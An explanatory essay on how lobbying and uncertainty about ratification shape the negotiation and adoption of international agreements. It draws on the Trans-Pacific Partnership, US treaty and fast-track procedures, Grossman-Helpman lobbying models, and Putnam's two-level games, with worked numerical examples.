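# Lobbying, Ratification Uncertainty and the Adoption of International Agreements

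## How agreements are signed and ratified, and what the models contain

Countries usually adopt an international agreement in two steps. Their governments negotiate and sign a text, and then each country decides at home whether to approve it, so an agreement that every government has signed may still never take effect. Companies, trade unions and other interest groups lobby at both steps. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this process, most of them of trade agreements. They use the models to study how lobbying changes an agreement's chances of approval, and how negotiators change the terms when they are unsure that it will pass.

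The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) is a well-known example of a trade agreement that failed at the second step, ratification. The United States and 11 other Asia-Pacific countries signed it on 4 February 2016, after eight years of negotiation and with hundreds of US firms lobbying in its favor. Congress never voted on it because President Obama never sent the bill that would have put it into US law, partly because of the contentious debate over the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Withdraws from the TPP*. On 23 January 2017, three days after taking office, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw as a signatory.

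That stopped the agreement for the other countries too. The TPP could take effect only if at least six signatories producing 85% of the group's economic output ratified it. The United States accounted for about 65%, so the other 11 had only about 35%. Japan and New Zealand ratified anyway. In March 2018 the 11 signed a modified version among themselves, and the Congressional Research Service's *TPP* (2018) notes that they suspended 20 provisions, some of which had been included because the United States insisted on them. The other countries had made concessions to get the United States to join.

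### Signature, ratification and entry into force

The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. A signature can bind a country by itself if the governments agree that it should, and most routine bilateral treaties enter into force this way, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. For more serious matters, governments normally sign subject to ratification. Such a signature settles the text and expresses a willingness to continue toward ratification, but it does not yet bind the country to the treaty. The country's only duty in the meantime is to refrain from acts that would defeat the agreement's object and purpose. That duty lapses once the country makes clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did when it notified its TPP partners.

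In international law, a country ratifies an agreement when, after signing it, it formally declares its consent to be bound, for instance by depositing a document with the United Nations. The delay between signature and ratification gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass any laws they need. The models describe what happens during that delay, and in them "ratification" means the domestic approval itself. The ratifier is the person or body whose approval the agreement needs, such as a legislature or the member who casts its deciding vote.

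Entry into force is when an agreement takes legal effect. Negotiators normally write the condition for this into the text, often as a minimum number of ratifications. If they don't, all the negotiating countries must consent. Ratification can take decades. The United States ratified the 1948 Genocide Convention only in 1988, and it has never ratified the United Nations convention on treaties, though its courts and executive branch generally treat much of that convention as customary law.

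### Approval routes in the United States

Most of the evidence on these models comes from the United States, where the ratifier depends on the agreement's legal form. Mulligan (2023) describes the main forms in *International Law and Agreements*.

An agreement that US law classes as a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present before the President can ratify it. If all 100 senators are present, 34 can block it. The Senate can also attach conditions, which the President must accept in order to ratify. Changes to the text itself need the other countries' agreement. In 1795 the Senate insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty that let Britain restrict US trade with the British West Indies, and Britain ratified the treaty without objecting.

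A congressional-executive agreement needs only an ordinary law, which both houses pass by simple majority. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way. The size of the required majority can decide whether an agreement passes. *Contesting an International Trade Agreement* (Cole, Lake and Zissimos, 2020) lists the votes on a dozen US trade agreements. The agreement with Central America passed the House 217 to 215 and the Senate 55 to 45, and the one with Oman passed the Senate 62 to 32. Neither Senate vote reached two thirds, so both agreements would have failed as treaties on the same votes.

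The President can also make some agreements alone, under the office's constitutional powers or an earlier treaty, as with the 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War. These agreements need no legislative approval, which removes most of the uncertainty about ratification, but they cannot change statutes. The President could make the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement alone because it required no change in US law, but usually could not do so for a trade agreement that lowers many regulatory barriers.

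Finally, governments can sign an accord that is not legally binding and needs no ratification, such as the Helsinki Accords, which 35 countries signed in 1975. Breaking such an accord may still damage a government's moral and political standing.

More than 90% of US international agreements have been some kind of executive agreement. The courts have never settled which subjects require a treaty. The State Department weighs eight factors, including the risks to the nation as a whole, the need for new legislation, past practice and the preference of Congress. The Senate has tried to settle the matter for arms control. When approving several arms control treaties, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on US forces or armaments only as treaties. An administration therefore has some choice over who ratifies an agreement, but less when the stakes are high.

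### Fast-track rules

Congress has often agreed to consider trade agreements under fast-track rules, officially called Trade Promotion Authority, which let it vote on the bill that implements an agreement but not amend it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) traces the modern version to the Trade Act of 1974. Once the President submits an agreement, a member must introduce the bill, committees cannot block it, debate is limited, and a simple majority in each house decides. In return, the President must pursue negotiating objectives set by Congress, and must notify and consult it during the process. Supporters argue that if Congress could rewrite the terms after signature, US negotiators would lose credibility and the final deal might collapse.

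Congress approved 17 trade agreements between 1979 and the lapse of fast track in 2021, all but one of them under these rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority*. Congress has also approved every agreement that a President submitted under them. Ratification is still uncertain, because Presidents choose when to submit an agreement and can hold back one that looks likely to lose, as happened with the TPP. Congress can also influence the text despite the ban on amendments. It had the administration renegotiate chapters of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, NAFTA's successor, and of some earlier agreements before it would consider them.

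The authority expired in July 2021. In 2026, the reference site PolicyRisk still listed it as lapsed and said that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration had requested renewal.

### Two stages, solved backwards

The models differ in their details but share two stages. In the first, negotiators choose the terms of the agreement. In the second, lobbies spend money and effort for or against those terms, and the ratifiers decide whether to approve them. If the agreement gets the ratifications it needs, the terms take effect. Otherwise, the policies already in place (the status quo) continue.

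Cole and colleagues apply this to a trade agreement between two countries. The governments announce a new tariff for each country. Exporters in each country want lower tariffs abroad, while firms that compete with imports want to keep tariffs at home. Both groups then make contributions to their own government, which decides whether to ratify. The old tariffs stay unless both governments ratify.

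Stage two is a yes-or-no decision on a fixed text, which is close to how fast track works. *Lobbying for Globalization* (Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti, 2022) can treat firms' lobbying on US trade bills as simply for or against because the President had negotiated every agreement in its data under fast track. This structure fits less well where a Senate can attach its own conditions.

One solves such a model by backward induction, which means starting at the last stage. For a given set of terms, one first works out how likely each ratifier is to approve them at each level of lobbying, and then how much each lobby would spend, given what it stands to gain or lose. The result is the adoption probability for those terms, the chance that the agreement obtains every ratification it needs. After repeating this for all the terms the negotiators might choose, one turns to the negotiators, who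 can do the same calculation and choose accordingly.

Suppose that a government would gain 15 from a demanding agreement and 10 from a modest one, both measured against the status quo. If either were certain to pass, it would prefer the demanding one. But the demanding agreement provokes so much opposition that it has only a 40% chance of being adopted, against 80% for the modest one. The expected gains are then 0.4 × 15 = 6 and 0.8 × 10 = 8, so a negotiator who takes the chance of adoption into account signs the modest agreement. A negotiator who considered only the terms would sign the demanding agreement, which would probably not be adopted.

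Anticipating ratification need not make agreements more modest. The example leaves out the contributions that a government itself receives from the lobbies. Cole and colleagues include them and find conditions under which the fight over ratification leads governments to deeper tariff cuts than standard trade theory predicts.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

If negotiators could foresee stage two exactly, they would have little reason to sign an agreement that was going to fail. A model in which signed agreements sometimes fail therefore needs uncertainty, which has three possible sources.

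One kind of uncertainty is that negotiators do not know the ratifier's preferences. A legislature may have a fairly definite win-set, the range of agreements it would accept over the status quo, but foreign negotiators and even its own government can only guess at the limits. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues include this uncertainty in their model, where firms decide how much to spend without knowing exactly how far politicians lean for or against an agreement. They note that in practice firms may not know whether an agreement has a majority in both houses.

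The political process involves chance even when everyone's preferences are known. In Cole and colleagues' main model, a lobby that spends more makes its government more likely to side with it, but never certain to. Their example is the Uruguay Round, a world trade agreement that negotiators had essentially completed in December 1993. Nearly a year later, after the House had approved it, President Clinton was still trying to persuade wavering senators.

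This arguably assumes randomness without explaining it, but an earlier version of their model partly explains where it comes from. In that version, the lobby that spends the most is certain to win, but the outcome is still unpredictable because each lobby varies its spending at random. If a lobby's spending were predictable, its rival could win by spending slightly more.

The remaining source is a change of government between signature and approval. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues attribute the TPP's failure to reach a vote to Trump's election. The election certainly ended the matter, but I doubt it was the only reason, since the Obama administration had almost a year after signing to send Congress a bill.

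An agreement can also be ratified after a change of government. The Bush administration signed agreements with Colombia, South Korea and Panama in 2006 and 2007, and Congress approved all three in October 2011, under President Obama.

These two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. Negotiators can learn more about a legislature's preferences by consulting it, as fast-track rules require. Consultation offers little protection against the effects of an election, and a quick vote after signature would probably help more. Lobbying on the agreement can change the odds in a close ratification vote, but it is unlikely to decide a presidential election.

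### Why two likely approvals can make an unlikely agreement

Uncertainty compounds when more than one country must ratify. Write ρ for the probability that the home country ratifies and ρ* for the probability that the foreign country does. If the agreement needs both, and the two outcomes are independent, the adoption probability is their product. With a 60% chance in each country:

ρ × ρ* = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

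If an agreement needs two countries to ratify it, and each independently has a 60% chance of doing so, the agreement has only a 36% chance of taking effect. If the same events swayed both countries so strongly that they always decided alike, that chance would be 60%. When decisions are independent, the chance falls quickly as more countries are required. An agreement that needed all of 12 countries, each with a 90% chance of ratifying, would take effect only about 28% of the time.

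How much a lobby can gain by influencing ratification at home also depends on the foreign country's chance of ratifying. If that chance is 60%, raising the home country's chance from 60% to 70% raises the probability of adoption from 36% to 42%. The gain is 6 points rather than 10 because the home decision changes nothing in the 40% of cases where the foreign country refuses. A lobby that expects a foreign refusal therefore has little reason to spend money at home, whether it supports or opposes the agreement.

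## Government support as a weighted sum of welfare and lobbying

The examples so far took each country's chance of ratifying as given. Working it out requires a model of what a government wants and how lobbies can change its decision. The most influential such model in trade economics is Grossman and Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994), in which a government cares about its population's welfare and the contributions it collects from organized groups. They wrote it to explain tariffs, but it also gives a simple rule for whether a government will accept an agreement.

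### Payments that depend on the policy

Owners in only some industries have formed lobbies. The lobbies move first, and each tells the government how much it would contribute under every policy the government might choose. A steel lobby might offer $2 million for a 5% tariff on imported steel, $3 million for a 10% tariff and nothing for free trade. The lobbies make their offers at the same time, and each takes the others' offers as given.

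Such offers are not formal contracts, and lobbies rarely announce them. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (Grossman and Helpman, 1995) explains that the government only needs to understand that what a group gives will depend on how the government treats it. In *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, an account of their work for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Grossman and Helpman describe trade policy as "for sale," with the policymaker as the seller and interest groups as buyers.

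The government then chooses the policy that maximizes

G = aW + C

Here W is national welfare in dollars, C is the total of all contributions, and a is the weight on welfare. If a is 2, the government would give up $2 in contributions for $1 of national welfare. It cares about welfare because its chances of reelection depend on how well voters are doing, and about contributions because it can spend them on campaigns. People outside organized groups affect the decision only as voters, through W.

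Suppose that a slightly higher steel tariff is worth $100,000 to the steel lobby and would cost the government $60,000, counting the lost welfare at weight a and any contributions lost from other groups. The lobby could offer $70,000 more for the higher tariff, and both would be better off. In equilibrium no lobby has such an opportunity left, so near the policy the government chooses, each lobby's offer changes by exactly as much as a small change in policy is worth to that lobby. Grossman and Helpman call this property local truthfulness. Because the offers track the lobbies' gains and losses, the government acts as if it were maximizing aW plus the welfare of the organized groups.

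The members of those groups are also part of the population, so their gains count twice, once inside W and once through their contributions. A dollar gained by an organized group has a weight of a + 1, while a dollar gained by anyone else has a weight of a. With a = 2, the organized group's dollar counts one and a half times as much. Maggi and Ossa (2019), in *Are Trade Agreements Good for You?*, leave out the bidding and give producers' profits extra weight directly. This simplification lets them study agreements on matters such as product standards, where producers in different countries may want the same thing.

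### Two governments that both face lobbies

*Trade Wars and Trade Talks* extends the model to two countries. In a trade war, each government sets its own tariffs and takes the other's as given. In trade talks, the lobbies in each country offer contributions to their own government, in amounts that depend on what both governments agree to do, and then the governments bargain. Grossman and Helpman assume only that the governments reach a deal that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. The outcome is the same as if a single mediator set both countries' policies while the lobbies of both countries bid for the mediator's favor.

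In trade talks, lobbies in different countries compete with each other, which they do not do in a trade war. Home steel producers want a tariff, while foreign steel exporters want an export subsidy, or at least a low export tax. If the two groups are equally powerful, the agreement gives each of them the same rate, say a 10% tariff and a 10% export subsidy. These cancel out, and prices, output and profits inside both countries are the same as under free trade. If one group is more powerful, it does better than under free trade at the other's expense. A group is more powerful if its industry produces more or if its government puts less weight on welfare (a lower a). Grossman and Helpman add that if lobbies could pay foreign politicians, every lobby would give only to the government with the lower a, at home or abroad.

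In this model, the talks may break down before the governments reach a deal, but a deal takes effect as soon as both accept it, so it cannot fail after they sign.

In their other 1995 paper, *The Politics of Free-Trade Agreements*, Grossman and Helpman study a decision that looks more like ratification. Two countries consider abolishing the tariffs between them. Each government either joins or keeps the status quo, and the agreement goes ahead only if both choose to join.

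### The rule for accepting an agreement

Write ΔW for the change in national welfare if the agreement takes effect. Let v_P be the total stake of the organized supporters, meaning what they would gain, and v_A the total stake of the organized opponents, meaning what they would lose. The supporters will pay up to v_P for acceptance, and the opponents up to v_A for rejection. The government gets aΔW from the agreement itself, so the opponents can outbid the other side only if v_A is larger than aΔW + v_P. The government therefore accepts the agreement if its lobbying-weighted support is positive:

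S = aΔW + v_P − v_A > 0

Take an agreement that would raise national welfare by 10, with a = 2. Organized supporters would gain 15 and organized opponents would lose 40. Support is then

S = 2 × 10 + 15 − 40 = −5

and the government rejects the agreement. Without any lobbying it would have accepted, because the welfare gain is worth 20 to it. The supporters' offer raises the value of accepting to 35. The opponents can beat that, since they would lose 40. They pay a little over 35, and are almost 5 better off than if the agreement had passed.

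The supporters pay nothing, because their offer was conditional on acceptance. Cole and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the model, since in practice both sides spend money on the same agreement. They instead use contest models, in which both sides pay before the government decides.

The agreement in this example fails even though the country as a whole would gain from it. The organized groups together would lose 25, and everyone else would gain 35. But the government gives everyone else's gains a weight of 2 and the organized groups' losses a weight of 3, so its support for the agreement is 2 × 35 − 3 × 25 = −5.

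The same weighting can lead a government to accept a harmful agreement. If an agreement lowered national welfare by 5 while organized groups gained 15 on balance, support would be −10 + 15 = 5, and the government would accept it. Grossman and Helpman found in the free trade paper that this is a serious possibility. Under a free trade agreement, an exporter can sell duty-free in a partner country whose tariff on outsiders still keeps prices high. The exporter gains and the partner's own producers lose little, but taxpayers, who have no lobby, bear the loss of tariff revenue on the imports that the exporter has displaced. The conditions that make an agreement politically viable therefore also make it more likely to reduce welfare.

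The rule assumes that lobbies on the same side will jointly offer as much as their combined stake justifies, but they might not. Suppose the opponents' 40 belongs to four separate lobbies with 10 each, and stopping the agreement would take more than 20 even if the supporters offered nothing. If each opponent expects the other three to offer nothing, it has no reason to offer anything, because it will not pay more than 20 to avoid losing 10. The agreement then passes without any contributions.

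Models in which several parties bid for the favor of one decision-maker often have more than one equilibrium. *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* (Boultzis, 2020) reviews the usual reasons for focusing on equilibria in which each bid reflects the bidder's true gain: they are easy to calculate, they are efficient for the bidders and the decision-maker together, and a bidder always has a truthful offer among its best replies. These are good reasons for using the rule as a benchmark, but they do not guarantee that scattered opponents will coordinate.

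Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale: Agenda-setting and Ratification in the Presence of Lobbying*, raises other objections to the 1994 model, arguing that it in effect gives lobbies full power over the agenda, that real lobbies do not offer a schedule of payments covering every possible policy, and that the model leaves out the legislature. The second objection does not apply to a yes-or-no decision, because each lobby then needs to offer only one payment. The missing legislature matters more, because applying the rule to ratification requires treating the ratifier as a single person, such as the legislator who casts the deciding vote, with that person's own value of *a*.

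### Adding a random shock

Under this rule, an agreement is certain either to pass or to fail. Adding a random shock to support gives a probability of passing instead. The shock represents anything between signature and the decision that might raise or lower the government's support, such as a rise in unemployment. The government accepts if S plus the shock is positive.

A common choice is a shock with a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that gives a simple formula. If s is the scale of the shock, the probability that the home country ratifies is

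ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−S/s))

With S = −5 and s = 10, ρ = 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38. The agreement that was certain to fail now has a 38% chance of success, because a shock of this scale is often larger than 5. If the scale were 1, the chance would be less than 1%, close to the original rule. If it were 100, the chance would be 49%, and the terms and the lobbying would hardly matter.

Any change in support now changes the probability, even if it would not have reversed the decision under the original rule. The table starts from the same agreement and changes one thing at a time.

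| Change to the agreement or the lobbying | Support | Without a shock | Chance with a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −5 | Fails | 38% |
| Unorganized consumers gain another 2 | −1 | Fails | 48% |
| Taxpayers pay the opponents 10 in compensation | 5 | Passes | 62% |
| Unorganized supporters who would gain 10 form a lobby | 5 | Passes | 62% |
| Opponents with half of the 40 at stake stop lobbying | 15 | Passes | 82% |

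The last two changes alter only who lobbies, not what anyone gains or loses from the agreement, yet one of them more than doubles the chance of ratification. Lobbying has the most effect when the decision is close. Near the starting point, each extra unit of support raises the probability of ratification by a little over 2 percentage points. If support were −50, 5 more units would raise it by less than half a point in total.

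The formula works if the lobbies see the shock before they make their offers, so that only the negotiators, who act earlier, don't know it. If the lobbies had to bid without knowing the shock, they would offer less, because a lobby that promised its entire stake would gain nothing from winning. An opponent with a stake of 40 would promise less than 40 and accept some risk of losing. The probability would still depend on welfare, stakes and organization, but the exact formula would be different.

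### Estimates of the weight on welfare

Everything in the rule turns on a. Economists have estimated it from the pattern of import barriers across industries, using the tariff that the 1994 model predicts:

t / (1 + t) = (I − α) / (a + α) × (X/M) / e

In this formula, t is the tariff, and I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not. α is the share of the population that belongs to organized groups. X/M is domestic output divided by imports, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises. Industries with a lobby get more protection when output is large relative to imports, because the producers gain more from a higher price while the country loses less.

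In an industry that has a lobby and whose output equals imports, with e = 2 and α = 0.1, the predicted tariff is 27% if a is 2 and less than 1% if a is 60. Low barriers therefore point to a high a.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, applied the formula to 107 US manufacturing industries in 1983. They used barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas and antidumping duties, because the United States negotiates its tariffs with other countries, whereas in the 1994 model a government acts alone. For each industry they measured the share of imports subject to such a barrier, which averaged 13%. They classified industries as organized or unorganized by the size of their campaign contributions. The model has no random element, so they added an error term to account for omitted influences and mismeasured protection.

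Goldberg and Maggi estimated the government's weight on welfare at between 0.981 and 0.986, where the weights on welfare and contributions add up to 1. This puts *a*, the ratio of the welfare weight to the contributions weight, at roughly 50 to 70. The 95% confidence interval for the welfare weight runs from 0.97 to 0.99, or about 32 to 99 for *a*. They could still reject the hypothesis that the government cares only about welfare. The pattern across industries broadly fitted the model. Among unorganized industries, those facing more import competition had more protection, as the model predicts. The model predicts the opposite among organized industries, but the evidence for this was weak. Goldberg and Maggi report that a separate test by Bandyopadhyay and Gawande in 1998 reached similar conclusions.

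### Why lobbying looks cheap

A welfare weight of *a* = 60 is hard to reconcile with how little lobbies seem to pay. If a policy costs the country $1, a government with that weight will adopt it only for at least $60 in contributions, so a lobby would buy only policies that brought it more than $60 for each dollar of national loss. Yet Gawande and Magee observe in *Free Riding and Protection for Sale* that numerous examples exist of special interests buying harmful policies cheaply.

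The estimate is puzzling partly because of how a is interpreted. A contribution reduces the welfare of the people who pay it, and Grossman and Helpman define a to allow for this. Suppose that a government values a dollar in its campaign fund at k times a dollar left with the public. Each dollar contributed then brings it a net benefit of only k − 1, and a equals 1/(k − 1). If a is 2, then k is 1.5. If a is 60, k is about 1.02. The estimate thus describes a government that values campaign money about 2% more than money in the public's hands, which sounds less public-spirited than a ratio of 60 to 1. However, this reinterpretation does not make policies any cheaper in the model, so the lobby would still have to pay the $60.

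Another possibility is that the data understate protection, which would inflate a. They certainly do for some industries. In Goldberg and Maggi's data, barriers covered only 7% of car imports, but Goldberg had earlier estimated that the limits on Japanese cars were equivalent to a tariff of about 60%. Goldberg and Maggi tested for this by doubling and tripling measured protection. Tripling the average of 13% gives 39%, near the top of the 20% to 40% range that Trefler calculated for the same barriers in 1993, as Gawande and Krishna report in *The Political Economy of Trade Policy* (2003). Even so, a fell only from about 70 to about 50, so mismeasurement on this scale explains little of the puzzle.

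Gawande and Magee's own explanation is free riding among firms. Protection for an industry helps every firm in it, including those that contribute nothing, so many firms leave the lobbying to others. The original model treats an industry as either fully organized or not organized at all. If an industry's lobby represents only some of its firms, it will offer less than the industry's full stake and get less protection. An economist who assumes that every firm contributes will conclude that the government resisted a large offer, and will overestimate a. Gawande and Magee revised the model to allow for partly organized industries and tested it on a new set of US trade barriers. They found that free riding by manufacturers can help resolve the puzzle.

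This explanation seems more promising than mismeasured barriers, and it also matters for ratification. Suppose opponents stand to lose 40 in total from the agreement, but firms that account for 20 of that loss leave the lobbying to the rest. The opponents will then offer at most 20 against the agreement, and an analyst who used the full 40 would underestimate its chances of ratification.

It is also unclear whether estimates of a from these barriers apply to agreements. Goldberg and Maggi considered estimating the trade talks model instead, but that would have required data on lobbying in the rest of the world. The politics of tariffs may also differ from the politics of other barriers. Gawande and Krishna describe Gawande's 1998 comparison of several explanations for US trade barriers. Interest-group pressure and the number of voters in an industry mattered most for barriers other than tariffs,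 while past levels of protection and concern for low-paid workers explained more for tariffs, which have long been the main subject of trade agreements.

If a were about 60 for agreements, support in the example above would be 60 × 10 + 15 − 40 = 575, and the agreement would almost certainly pass. Lobbies could stop an agreement only if organized losses, net of organized gains, were more than 60 times the national gain. Votes as close as the House's 217 to 215 on the agreement with Central America would still be possible, but they would mean that the national gain was tiny compared with what the organized groups stood to win or lose, or that the deciding legislators cared much less about national welfare than the estimates suggest.

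## Negotiating without knowing what the ratifier will accept

The acceptance rule shows whether a government will approve an agreement with given terms. Political scientists have paid more attention to the earlier stage, in which negotiators choose terms that someone at home could still reject. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game, and most later work builds on that idea. In this game, a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with the legislators, ministries, parties and interest groups at home whose support the agreement needs.

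### The Bonn summit and the win-set

Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States promised to end price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. The governments kept almost all of these promises.

In each country, some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but were too weak to get it adopted on their own. Chancellor Schmidt's advisers favored a stimulus, while the finance ministry, the central bank and a coalition partner opposed it. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and let foreign governments push him into a policy he privately favored. The summit also allowed deals that were impossible within one country. A politician who opposed higher oil prices might accept them in return for export jobs, but those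 jobs depended on faster growth abroad, which only foreign governments could supply.

A country's win-set is the set of agreements its ratifier would accept. A deal must lie in both countries' win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. A country's win-set is smaller if it needs a larger majority to ratify or if it would lose little by having no agreement.

Disagreement at home can enlarge the win-set. Suppose that 45% of legislators would accept plan A but not plan B, another 45% would accept B but not A, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Either plan would pass with 55% of the vote. If instead 90% would accept only A and 10% would accept either, B could not pass. A foreign government that can offer only B would do better with the divided legislature.

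Putnam also distinguishes two ways a government can fail to keep its word. In a voluntary defection, the government could carry out the agreement but gains more by breaking it. In an involuntary defection, the government wants to carry out the agreement but cannot get approval at home. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks in the 1960s, for example, US negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to approve the change.

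The distinction between deliberate and involuntary defection matters because the usual remedy for cheating, the prospect of losing future cooperation, does not help a government that cannot win a vote. At Bonn, the negotiators worried mainly about whether President Carter could fulfill his commitment on oil prices. They included no protection against deliberate cheating, and Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a defection was deliberate, and a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

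### Schelling's conjecture

A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it can also give the country with the small win-set better terms. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that negotiators often gain power when the other side can see that they are unable to make concessions. This claim is now known as Schelling's conjecture.

Suppose two countries are dividing gains of 100, and each country's ratifier would accept any share of at least 30. The home country could get anything from 30 to 70. If it changes its rules so that only a share of at least 55 could pass, the range narrows to 55 to 70. If it needs at least 75, no deal is possible. US negotiators used this kind of leverage in the Panama Canal talks, where the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

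The tactic has a drawback when the other side is unsure what the ratifier will accept. A deal that might fail is worth less to the foreign government, which will ask for better terms to make up for the risk. It may also exaggerate its doubts to get them. A negotiator therefore does best to convince the other side that the proposed deal will pass but that a slightly more generous one would not. Before Bonn, Carter sent Senator Byrd to see Schmidt, and then discussed his own political problems with Schmidt at length. According to Putnam, this persuaded Schmidt that Carter could not free oil prices at once but could do so by 1981.

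If constraints help, a negotiator might want to create one. *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining* (Mo 1995) studies a negotiator who can give a domestic agent a veto over the agreement before bargaining with a foreign country. When the foreign country does not know the negotiator's preferences, the negotiator will refuse a veto to an agent whose preferences are too far from the negotiator's own. But this rules out only agents with extreme views, so a surprisingly wide range of others would receive a veto. The negotiator grants one partly because the foreign country can learn something about the negotiator's preferences from that choice. Granting a veto is more credible than claiming to be tough because it requires the negotiator to give up some control over whether there is a deal.

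### A ratifier who can wait for a better deal

In the example with shares of 55 and 75, the constraint works because the ratifier prefers the status quo to some of the possible deals. Humphreys (2007), in *Strategic Ratification*, asks whether a ratifier who prefers every possible deal to the status quo can still affect the terms. In most earlier models, such a ratifier had no effect on the terms because they would approve any deal.

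In Humphreys's model, two negotiators take turns proposing terms. If the other negotiator accepts a proposal, it goes to the ratifier. If either that negotiator or the ratifier rejects it, the talks go to another round and the negotiators switch roles. All three know one another's preferences and dislike delay. The ratifier may reject an acceptable deal because a better one is coming.

The ratifier makes no difference if waiting a round would never bring a deal worth the delay. Otherwise, the usual result supports Schelling, in that the negotiator whose offer the ratifier prefers gets better terms and the other gets worse ones, whoever makes the proposal.

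The effect can be large. Suppose the home and foreign negotiators are dividing a dollar, and each values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now. If the foreign negotiator proposes first and there is no ratifier, the home country gets about 47 cents. With a home ratifier who receives a tiny fraction of the home country's share and values next round's dollar at 99 cents, the home country gets about 91 cents, according to Humphreys's formulas. The foreign negotiator is in effect bargaining with the ratifier, who loses little by waiting. If the ratifier received none of the home country's share, they would have no reason to hold out, and the home country would again get about 47 cents.

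A ratifier can also hurt both negotiators. In one of Humphreys's examples, the negotiators disagree about one issue but agree on a second, where the ratifier wants the opposite. To satisfy the ratifier, one of them has to give way on the second issue, and the negotiators' payoffs fall from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7. This happens only when the negotiators are very impatient and have little room for compromise.

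This model fits best where a rejection reopens the talks rather than ending them. Congress acted like Humphreys's ratifier when it had the administration renegotiate parts of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement before considering it. Putnam suggests that Senator Lodge may similarly have opposed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 in the hope of a second version he liked better. The model cannot explain why signed agreements fail, because in it negotiators know exactly what the ratifier will accept.

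### When negotiators misjudge their own legislature

On 1 March 2003, the Turkish parliament rejected an agreement that would have let 62,000 US troops cross Turkey to open a northern front against Iraq. Ships carrying 35,000 soldiers were already waiting off the coast. Kıbrıs (2012), in *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure*, uses this case to show that a government can badly misjudge its own legislature. Three weeks before the vote, parliament had let US advance teams modernize Turkish ports and airports, which misled both governments about how it would vote on the troops.

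Such mistakes seem to be common. Kıbrıs quotes Peter Evans, who concluded in a 1993 review of case studies that leaders were often wrong about what they could get ratified at home, and not much better at judging it than their foreign counterparts.

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, each negotiator knows what the ratifier at home will accept, but the foreign negotiator does not. The domestic constraint may or may not improve the terms, but it does not put ratification at risk, because each negotiator knows the limit at home. In the second, the negotiators do not know their own ratifiers' limits, so the ratifiers, who vote yes or no on the agreed terms, may reject them.

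In Iida's second case, a constrained negotiator may still gain on average. Suppose two countries would split 100 equally if neither needed ratification. Because the home ratifier is hard to please, they instead agree to give the home country 70, and this agreement has an 80% chance of ratification. The home country's expected gain is 0.8 × 70 = 56, more than the 50 it would have received without the constraint. The foreign country's expected gain is 0.8 × 30 = 24. Schelling's conjecture can therefore hold even when the constraint sometimes blocks the agreement.

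### How deep an agreement to sign

Uncertainty about the ratifier also affects how demanding the negotiator makes the agreement. Let the agreement's depth d run from 0 (the status quo) to 1 (so demanding that no ratifier would accept it). The ratifier approves any agreement up to some limit. The negotiator knows only that this limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so an agreement of depth d passes with probability 1 − d.

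If the agreement takes effect, it is worth d to the negotiator, and if it fails, it is worth nothing. The expected value of signing at depth d is

d × (1 − d)

The expected value is largest at d = 1/2, where the agreement has a 1/2 chance of adoption and an expected value of 1/4. A shallower agreement would be more likely to be adopted but worth less if adopted, and a deeper one would fail too often.

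With two ratifiers whose limits are independent, the expected value becomes

d × (1 − d)²

Its slope is (1 − d)(1 − 3d), which is zero at d = 1/3. The negotiators therefore sign a shallower agreement, which has a (2/3)² = 4/9 chance of adoption, compared with 1/4 if they had stayed at d = 1/2. Reducing the depth by a third keeps the chance of adoption almost as high as with one ratifier.

The table adds a case in which the negotiator has a much better idea of the ratifier's limit, and another in which twelve countries must all ratify.

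| Ratifiers and their limits | Depth signed | Adoption probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, limit between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| One, limit between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.40 |
| Two, limits between 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 44% | 0.15 |
| Twelve, limits between 0 and 1 | 0.08 | 38% | 0.03 |

With twelve ratifiers, uncertainty does most of its harm by leading negotiators to settle for shallower terms, rather than by causing ratification votes to fail. A count of failed ratifications would therefore understate the harm, because it would miss the deeper agreements that negotiators never tried to sign.

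The second row shows that better information can make an agreement shallower. The ratifier's average limit is still 0.5, but the negotiator can now guarantee approval by signing at 0.4, and a deeper agreement is not worth the risk. The expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.40 although the depth falls. In this example, ratification fails only when the negotiator is unsure enough about the limit to sign an agreement that might be rejected.

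### Elections between signature and ratification

Negotiators may also be unsure because the legislature that will vote on the agreement has not been elected yet. Milner and Rosendorff's 1997 article treats elections and divided government, in which the executive and the legislature have different preferences, as constraints on opening trade. In their model, as Kıbrıs describes it, an election takes place between negotiation and ratification, so consulting the current members does not help.

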